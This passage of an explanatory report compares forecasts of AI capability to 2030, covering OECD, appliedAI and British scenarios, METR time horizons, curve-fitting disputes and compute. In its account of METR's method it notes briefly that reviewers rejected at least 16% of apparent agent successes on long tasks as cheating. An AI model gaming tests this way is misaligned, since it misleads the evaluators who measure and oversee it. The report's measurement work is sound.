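# Will AI progress in science, engineering and industry stall or continue? How the forecasts are made and revised

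## What it means for AI progress to stall or continue

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that handle many kinds of task, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, improved quickly in the first half of the 2020s, and forecasters disagree about whether this will continue. Some expect that by about 2030 the best systems will carry out, with little supervision, computer-based projects that take a professional a month. Others think it possible that the systems of 2030 will resemble those of 2025, which are quick and well informed but can do only a few hours' worth of work at a time and need a person to supply the background and check the result. In the first case, a drug company or a machine builder would have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, while in the second it would gain most from fitting existing systems into its work.

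Forecasters disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "stall" and "continue" mean. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, from a stall to an acceleration, and decline to say how likely each one is. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook for European decision-makers, gives a stall a probability of 5%. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, none of them a stall. The three reports use different starting points, end dates and measures, so anyone who compares only their labels can mistake a difference in definition for a difference in outlook.

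### Capability, adoption and the tests

Capability means what an AI system can do when set up properly, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is the spread of existing systems into work. A hospital may have software that reads scans reliably but not use it, because its lawyers worry about liability or its staff have no time to change their routine. The distinction matters most in applied domains, the fields where success depends on results in the world, such as drug development, engineering and manufacturing. For example, a molecule that looks promising in a computer model must still pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before it can become an approved drug.

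AI progress stalls, or plateaus, when the best systems stop becoming more capable or improve only marginally, even if more people keep adopting existing systems. Progress continues when capability grows at about the pace of recent years, slows when it grows less quickly, and accelerates when it grows faster.

Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score different systems. A benchmark saturates when scores come so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use them to tell systems apart. HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, had reached that point by early 2026, when the best score was 96.2%, according to the appliedAI Institute. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off even if systems keep improving, which is easy to mistake for a stall in ability.

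The software around a model also affects its score, sometimes by a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With two settings that kept the reasoning and condensed older material, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, while those two percentages imply a nearly fivefold one, and they may not cover the same games. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings that any customer can switch on but ruled out software built for the test itself. An earlier trial supports that distinction.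 With hand-made software around it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game and 0% in an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and much of the progress so far has come from developers using more of it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little supervision. Forecasters often describe agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need.

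A verifiable task is one whose answer somebody can check quickly, cheaply and clearly. For example, a program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof or rejects it. The Government Office for Science explains in its glossary that developers can train systems on such tasks with huge amounts of reliable feedback, and Hobbs and colleagues expect the fastest gains there. It is harder to train a system to predict whether a new alloy will last twenty years in a turbine, because finding out is slow and expensive. AI can therefore progress rapidly in mathematics and code while progressing slowly elsewhere.

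A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for people to test plans against it. Scenarios may overlap or leave some futures out, but the percentages given to a set of outcomes will add up to 100 only if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every case. Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios do not cover everything plausible, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several of its scenarios. Only the appliedAI Institute designed its three outcomes to cover every case without overlapping, and only it attaches percentages.

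### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues published their scenarios in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine specialists, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and had a wider OECD expert group review the drafts. They also extended past trends to give each scenario indicative numbers, such as the length of software task that the best system completes half the time.

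| Scenario | The best systems in 2030 | Software task completed half the time | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of some hours; need detailed instructions, background and review; still invent facts | 4 hours | Airliner speed, flat after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks of hours or days; people define the work and review important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
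| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks in digital settings; people set direction and limits | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all mental work; pursue and revise broad goals | More than a month | The fall in DNA sequencing costs, 2000 to 2020 |

The descriptions are based on nine scales that the OECD uses to compare AI with people, from language and problem solving to vision and robotics. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, every score stays the same. If it slows, the scores for language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to judge one's own reasoning) each rise by one level. If it continues, problem solving and metacognition rise from 2 to 4. If it accelerates,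 seven of the nine scores reach 5.

The two scales for physical work trail the others. They gain no full level when progress slows, reach 3 when it continues, and stop at 4 even when it accelerates. In the second scenario, a manufacturer could therefore have much better design software but robots that still need the same controlled surroundings.

Each scenario also has variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "AI as a narrow tool", systems get better at solving problems in limited areas such as coding, theorem proving or materials design, but the skill does not carry over to other areas and they cannot string tasks together towards a larger aim. Hobbs and colleagues classify this as a stall. Under their scheme, progress in mathematics alone would not show that AI had escaped a general plateau, because that would require gains across several kinds of work.

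The authors gave no probabilities because they judged the uncertainty too great. Nobody could tell them whether larger training runs would keep improving AI systems, whether training in step-by-step reasoning would carry over from mathematics and code to less well-defined problems, or whether systems would learn to retain what they learn while working. Most interviewees expected an outcome in the range of the second and third scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some that range included a stall, and for some it included systems beyond human level. They also had little confidence in their own dates.

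The paper declines to give percentages for its four scenarios, and nine interviews could hardly have supported them. But giving the scenarios equal length makes them seem equally likely, which the paper's reasoning does not support. The case for a stall rests largely on the possibility that gains from larger models may fade and new methods may fail to appear. The paper also judges that some new methods are likely by 2030, given the past record, and that even disappointing returns should bring some improvement. It uses "plausible" to mean something close to "not ruled out".

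The cut-off date matters too. Hobbs and colleagues quantified the stall by taking the best software performance they knew of, about two hours, and doubling it once, to about four. By February 2026, when their paper appeared, the research organisation METR had measured 12 hours, a figure which the Government Office for Science cites. That figure is for software tasks at a 50% success rate and is weak evidence about other work. For software, though, it had already ruled out the stall as written, in which the systems of 2030 are close to those of 2025. A later stall from a higher level is still possible, and the paper allows for one in which systems advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

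### The appliedAI projections and their thresholds

The appliedAI Institute looks 36 months ahead and separates its three projections by a single thing, the speed at which capability grows. Regulation, adoption and public reaction count as consequences. In its assessment of 6 August 2026 it gives these probabilities:

- Plateau, 5%: systems improve only marginally on today's best, mostly in cost, speed and reliability, and change comes from wider use.
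- Continued pace, 50%: steady gains, with agents that complete multi-step work under moderate supervision.
- Accelerated pace, 45%: gains that build on one another, possibly with sudden jumps, as AI contributes to AI research.

The institute tracks four "drivers" to reach these figures. Each must be highly uncertain over the three years, affect the speed of progress and leave visible evidence. The institute thinks compute is not uncertain enough to qualify, because companies have already decided on most of the data centres that will open by 2029. The scheme therefore treats compute as a background condition and has no separate row for a shortage of chips or power.

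The long version of the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, with evidence from February 2026, adds several of the numerical marks below. Among the tests used, SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in software projects, which a system has to fix with working code. In the "Verified" version, people have confirmed that every problem is solvable. OSWorld tests the use of an ordinary desktop computer, and people score about 72% on it. GAIA consists of research questions that take several steps and a web browser to answer, and people score 92%.

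| Driver | Plateau | Continued pace | Accelerated pace | Institute's reading, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System designs and training methods | ARC-AGI-2 stays below 50% | Steady gains from existing methods | ARC-AGI-2 approaches human level | ARC-AGI-2: 84.6% |
| Agents | SWE-bench below 80% | SWE-bench and OSWorld about 90%, GAIA near 80% | SWE-bench above 95%, OSWorld near 100%, GAIA above 90% | SWE-bench Verified 79.2%, OSWorld 73%, GAIA 74.55% |
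| AI in software and AI research | Productivity up 10–20% | Productivity up 50–70% | AI writes over 90% of code and runs experiments alone | About 90% of Anthropic's code; productivity up 67% |
| Humanoid robots | Cost stays above $50,000 | Over 50,000 a year by 2028, at $20,000–30,000 | Over 100,000 a year, below $20,000 by 2028 | 10,000–15,000 shipped in 2025, at $30,000–150,000 in 2026 |

On ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, the institute set the plateau mark at 50% after Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the year's public competition, whose entries have to run without an internet connection, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%. Because a best score cannot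 fall, the result on this test will be "no plateau" whatever happens by 2029. That result will reflect how fast systems improved up to early 2026 and give no information about the three years that the forecast covers.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, shows how quickly tests now stop being useful. When it appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that lets a model keep notes between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results ARC Prize released in December include a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special adapter, which Faisal also reports.

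Models clearly got better at new puzzles during 2026, though probably by less than the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% suggests. The scoring exaggerates early weakness. A model's score on each level is the number of moves a person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared, so if a person needs 10 moves and the model 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for a level it solved. The later scores may also partly reflect preparation, since Opus 5 came out after the format was public. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3.

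The thresholds for agents have a different weakness. The SWE-bench Verified score was 79.2%, less than one point below the plateau ceiling of 80%, so a slightly better model would rule out a plateau on that measure. The appliedAI Institute treats 90% both as the level to expect if the current pace continues and as a sign of acceleration, and it does the same with 50,000 robots a year. The 95% threshold is unambiguous. SWE-bench also feeds two of the four drivers, so one good result moves the assessment twice. The August page still uses scores from early 2026 for SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA. It also lists HumanEval and LiveCodeBench (91.7%), where scores are already too high to measure much further progress.

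In AI research, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI is at the edge of the accelerated column, while the 67% rise in productivity falls under continued pace. Productivity is the better guide, because a laboratory can have AI write nearly all its code and still have to wait for people to decide what to try next. Robot sales in 2025 were well below both volume thresholds. The Chinese maker Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, which is below the price threshold for acceleration, but a price means little without a description of what the robot can do. Most humanoids still run for only one to four hours on a battery.

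The institute combines the four drivers by judgement, with roughly equal weights, and regards AI's contribution to AI research as what separates a continued from an accelerated pace. It gives a plateau a 5% probability, arguing that all four drivers would have to stagnate at once. The drivers' dependence on one another weakens this argument. The institute itself says that better designs make better agents, which speed up research, and that in a plateau a constraint in one area would hold back the others. A common cause, such as diminishing returns from current training methods, could stop several drivers together, so their number alone is not enough to justify the 5%.

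The institute adds that no major expert predicts stagnation. This is consistent with the OECD interviews, since a person can call a stall plausible and still give it only one chance in twenty. The 45% for acceleration relies heavily on the public timelines of people who run AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The split did not change between the February evidence and the August assessment, despite the gains in between.

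### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June 2026 so that ministries could test policies against them. It did not try to estimate how likely they are. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, worker displacement and cooperation between states. The scenarios combine these scores but use only three levels of capability.

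In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI progress slows and reaches only the lowest level. AI outperforms experts in verifiable fields and writes nearly all code, but it struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs a person to step in. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues to the middle level, where AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, including tasks that take a month or longer. In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029.

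Even the lowest score on this capability scale assumes continued progress. The office states that a score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The scale begins roughly where the OECD's second scenario does. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts whom the office thanks for review and advice, and both documents use month-long tasks to mark continued progress. Their similarities should therefore not count as two independent findings.

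### One world, different names

Whether AI progress has stalled depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose that in August 2026 the best system can complete half of software tasks that are twenty hours long, and that in August 2029 the best system can complete half of those that are twenty-five hours long. Between those dates, companies have made their products cheaper and easier to use, but other abilities have barely improved.

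The appliedAI Institute measures from the best systems at the time of its assessment, so it would class this as a plateau, an outcome to which it gives a probability of 5%. Hobbs and colleagues measure from 2025, when the figure was about two hours. A twelvefold increase from there does not fit a scenario in which systems stop at four hours, so the nearest description is "progress slows". The lowest category in the British scheme is slow progress, which would include this world too. Two forecasters could therefore have the same world in mind when one calls a stall very unlikely and the other calls slow progress quite likely.

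Timing causes a similar confusion. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028. Most of the institute's three years could then pass at the usual pace, and the whole period might count as "continued pace" even though progress had faded by the end. The institute also plans to revisit its assumptions every year. If "today's best systems" means those of 2027 in the next edition, a plateau will be measured from a higher level. A forecast of a stall is definite only if it specifies the starting level, the date by which to judge it, and the kinds of work that have to stop improving.

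Even if AI progress stalled in the strict sense, AI's effects could keep growing, according to the appliedAI Institute, because organisations take time to adopt existing systems. The institute says public bodies often need 12 to 24 months to buy a large computer system, so one that began the process in late 2026 might install the result in 2028, even if no better model had appeared since. In the institute's plateau projection, factories still improve their quality control, with large firms ahead of small ones, and employers still hire fewer beginners for routine analysis. The institute cites falls in employment of 6% to 20% among young workers in the most exposed occupations, which happened with systems that already exist.

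The British scenarios separate capability from adoption most clearly. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but adoption and worker displacement both score 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition limit how much freedom AI is given, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best commercial ones, and businesses adapt them at low cost and give them more freedom. The economy grows considerably, and workers in technology, finance and professional services are laid off.

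Conversely, the Government Office for Science warns that higher capability might coexist with low adoption if access is scarce or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold. Someone who looked only at output and employment would then see a stall even though the systems were still improving. Rising use doesn't necessarily mean that systems are improving either, because firms may only be catching up with what systems could do two years earlier. Test results are therefore needed to judge capability, and figures for use, output and jobs to judge adoption and its effects. However, a long failure to earn money from AI could eventually cut the investment that drives capability.

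Which of the two matters more depends on who is asking. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its planning, it kept only the three that assume highly capable AI. It wanted to know how the health system would deploy, govern and get value from such AI.

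## Extending past trends, and the dispute over the curve

The simplest forecast of AI capability assumes that systems will keep improving at their recent pace. Such a forecast requires a measure that does not saturate, usually METR's time horizon. The time horizons of the best models released since 2019 have grown exponentially, so they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Researchers disagree about whether this exponential growth is already ending.

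### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. For the human completion time, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. METR then gives an AI agent the same tasks and instructions, and runs it six times on each task. A program checks the results, and staff review suspicious runs for cheating.

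For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the chance of success. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write it like this:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of completing it. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and β, from the results. The horizon is h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. At the 80% horizon, the expression inside σ equals log 4, so t = h / 4^(1/β).

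OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum writer tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 would be unreliable on one-hour tasks but would still complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

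The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

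### Doubling times and the latest values

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026, release note for Time Horizon 1.1). With the newer data, METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

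The individual values come from three accounts of METR's measurements. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) covers the horizon from the first ChatGPT model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a member of METR's staff, covers the two Opus models. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) discusses the value for Claude Mythos Preview.

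| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
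| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | Marcus |

The rows are not all based on the same set of tasks. Lee gives GPT-5 about three hours, probably because METR had changed the set by then.

The figures at the bottom of the table are unreliable. METR warns that its suite cannot properly measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by summer 2026 it had published no horizon for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in November with far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design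 new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

### How far to trust the numbers

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to set an upper limit. To place a model, METR needs both tasks that it can do and tasks that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. For many of the long tasks that remained, METR had only estimates of the human time. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, since reviewers who checked runs on tasks longer than eight hours rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes, according to Metavert.

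These errors affect the level of the horizon far more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers.

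Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how human time translates into difficulty for AI, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in those years took less improvement in ability. The growth since then, from 40 minutes to half a day and more, has been on tasks where difficulty rises faster with length.

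A more basic objection is that the tasks differ from much real work, which depends on colleagues, knowledge of the project and a sense of what is worth doing. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of them punish mistakes or limit resources, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires with no background in the project, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Marcus calls the 50% standard a low bar, since a firm can seldom use a system that fails half the time. These objections weaken any claim about what a given horizon is worth to an employer, but they do not account for a steady rise on unchanged tasks.

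### The OECD's four lines to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues used the trend to quantify their OECD scenarios. For each of seven kinds of task, they took the length of the longest task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate and the doubling time observed so far. The length was 137 minutes for software, doubling every seven months, and 741 minutes for science questions, doubling every two and a half months. It was shorter for physical tasks, at 1.8 minutes for simulated robots, doubling every six months, and 93 minutes for self-driving cars, doubling only every 20 months.

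From each starting point they drew four lines:

- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- If it continues, the doubling time stays the same.
- If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

For software, counting from October 2025, the stalled line ends at about 4.6 hours. By mid-2030, the slowing line reaches about 57 hours and the continuing line about 585 hours, after exactly eight doublings. The accelerating line passes the paper's upper limit of one month in early 2029. Hobbs and colleagues set that limit because they doubt that the measure means much for longer tasks. The accelerating line also could not extend past August 2031, when it would become infinite, because its doubling times of 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.67 months and so on add up to only 70 months.

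The paper's month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is a calendar month counted day and night. A person working 40 hours a week works only about 170 hours in a month. The "24 days" given for continued progress are therefore 24-hour days, equal to about three and a half months of full-time work. Reading them as 24 eight-hour working days understates the forecast by a factor of three.

The rates of 30% and 10% are illustrative, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. Nobody can yet measure the real rate, and a small change in the assumed one moves the forecast by years. In their calculations, the accelerated scenario arrives in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it is 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

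The 12-hour measurement for Opus 4.6 that ruled out the stall was also far above the other three lines. All four lines have nearly the same first doubling, so by February 2026 they had reached only about three and a half hours, below even the bottom of the measurement's interval, 5.3 hours. The lines are still below the interval if they start from Lee's three hours for GPT-5.

### A curve with a ceiling

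Ge and colleagues dispute that METR's data show exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, the same S-shape as above, to their horizons over time:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

In this formula, d is the release date, δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise, and γ is the ceiling. Growth on this curve speeds up until the inflection point and slows down after it. METR had judged any inflection to be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' best fit puts it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

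That date is enough to work out the ceiling. The second derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which changes sign only where σ equals one half, so at the inflection h is γ/2 and the ceiling is twice the value reached on that day. This holds whatever scale the curve is fitted on, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizon itself, not to its logarithm. METR's values for o3 in April and Grok 4 in July were 92 and 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and so a ceiling of about 206 minutes (3 hours 26 minutes). Using o3's value alone gives a ceiling of just over 3 hours, and using Grok 4's gives 3 hours 40 minutes.

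METR had already measured a horizon above the curve's ceiling when the paper appeared. It published its result for Opus 4.5, about five hours, on 19 December 2025, and the paper is dated 9 February 2026. Opus 4.6 then reached about three and a half times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview nearly five times. Even the lower end of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling by a third to allow for METR's change of tasks brings it to about 4.5 hours, which is still below the Opus 4.5 result.

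The curve failed so quickly partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits a straight line to the horizon's logarithm. When the error is measured in minutes, underestimating GPT-4's four minutes by a factor of ten adds less to it than missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 3%. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise by similar numbers of minutes. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR never tried to minimise that quantity. If Ge and colleagues had fitted the same S-shape to the logarithm of minutes, with the same inflection, the ceiling would have been 103 squared minutes, or about 177 hours.

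Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also note that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. The later measurements rule out a ceiling of three to four hours on METR's software tasks, but not a higher one.

### Why early data barely constrain a ceiling

A sigmoid is almost the same as an exponential well before its inflection. Since σ(x) = eˣ · (1 − σ(x)), a sigmoid at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it began as, and at 10% it is 10% below. Gaps this small can't be seen in METR's time-horizon estimates, which may be off by a factor of two. The bend begins to stand out only near the inflection, where the shortfall is 50%.

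One can also move the ceiling without changing the early part of the curve. If the horizon doubles every seven months at first, a curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection seven months later runs through practically the same early points. So does one with sixteen times the ceiling and an inflection 28 months later. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves, saying that small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. This ambiguity weakens the case of confident optimists as much as that of sceptics, because one would expect years of steady doubling both from a trend with no limit and from one whose limit is still a few doublings away.

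### How a series of sigmoids can look exponential

The other model in the paper offers a reason for growth to slow. Ge and colleagues split a system's ability into that of the base model, which developers train on large amounts of text, and the gain from training it to reason step by step, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base-model term, b, and the reasoning term, r, each follow their own sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, METR's line looks straight because gains from reasoning accelerated just as the gains from larger base models were fading.

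The paper also proves that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows at a falling rate as one component after another levels off, and is flat after the last inflection. To keep the line straight, developers have to find a new method each time an old one is exhausted. If each method multiplies the horizon by eight over 21 months and then adds nothing, and its successor arrives just in time, the horizon doubles three times every 21 months. On METR's chart, this would be hard to tell from a steady seven-month doubling. If no successor arrives, growth stops, and the earlier data would have shown no sign that it was about to.

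This version is harder to refute than the single curve, but it still makes a prediction. By June 2026 both components have passed their inflection points or are just reaching them, so b and the reasoning term can each grow by less than a factor of two. The horizon could therefore grow less than fourfold from its June level. Ge and colleagues say the projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026, which puts it at roughly five hours in April. Mythos Preview's measured horizon was about 16 hours, so the projection was too low by a factor of three before the plateau began.

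Growth is fastest around an inflection point, so the continued gains that METR found in November 2026 came too early to show whether a plateau will follow. But the main disagreement is about whether new methods as significant as reasoning will keep coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to specialists because fitting a curve to the horizon data cannot answer it.

### Doubling every four months or every seven

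Even without a ceiling, the forecast depends heavily on which past period is extended. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, it reaches h₀ · 2^(m/T) after m months. The table starts both lines from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and converts the hours into full-time work.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 39 hours (1 week) | 96 hours (over 2 weeks) |
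| February 2028 | 129 hours (3 weeks) | 768 hours (4 to 5 months) |
| February 2030 | 1,391 hours (8 months) | 49,152 hours (about 25 years) |

The lines differ by a factor of about two and a half after one year and by a factor of 35 after four years. The measure would no longer work at the last projected task length, 25 years, because METR could not pay people to spend that long on a test task.

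For nearer dates, the starting value matters as much as the pace. The slower line reaches tasks one working month long in spring 2028, and the faster one does so in May 2027. If both lines start from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, those dates slip to January 2029 and October 2027. Starting from 66 hours puts both in 2026. The data are therefore too imprecise to support a forecast that names a single month for the arrival of month-long tasks.

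The shorter doubling time deserves more weight in forecasts for the next year or two, because it fits the models since 2023 and the latest values lie on or above the trend line it implies. It is a weaker guide to 2030, because developers would have to keep up an unusually fast pace for several more years.

### A broader index

The time horizon covers mainly software, so it helps to check it against a broader measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It can also add harder benchmarks when old ones saturate. Index points do not translate directly into hours or money, but if models gain more points per year than before, the pace of progress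 has changed.

Whether the pace of progress has changed depends on which models are counted. Marcus pointed out in May 2026 that Mythos Preview, whose time horizon had caused alarm, was not far off the trend on the ECI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models make that reading untenable.

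The evidence on unreleased models comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw test scores for all its models, including three more capable than any available to the public. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that the line through the scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR estimates that progress since then has been 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. If growth had been sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025, the line would have flattened instead.

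The finding covers one company and well-specified tests, and outsiders can check only part of it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Much of the withheld evidence concerns the cause of the speed-up and possible bottlenecks, which is very important for predicting how long the faster pace can last, but less so for judging whether scores have risen faster so far.

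Since METR's original suite ran out, some forecasters have converted ECI scores into time horizons for the newest models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these horizons with results OpenAI and Google report from their own research work, and finds that the converted horizons are far too long. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. If the pattern holds there too, when the time horizon on METR's chart doubles again, the length of real research tasks that a laboratory can hand over to AI will less than double.

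## What keeps progress going and what could stop it

Forecasters cannot tell from fitted curves alone how long the doublings will last, so they also look at what developers put into AI systems: chips, electricity, money, data, better methods and, increasingly, the work of AI systems themselves. A shortage of any of these would slow progress, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much.

### Effective compute

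A developer can make a model more capable by spending more compute on it, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a training run now achieves as much as a run with six times the compute would have achieved a year ago. The growth factors multiply, so if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold.

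Forecasters usually assume that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which means that every tenfold increase adds about the same number of points on a broad index such as the ECI. On that scale the two contributions add up. In natural logarithms:

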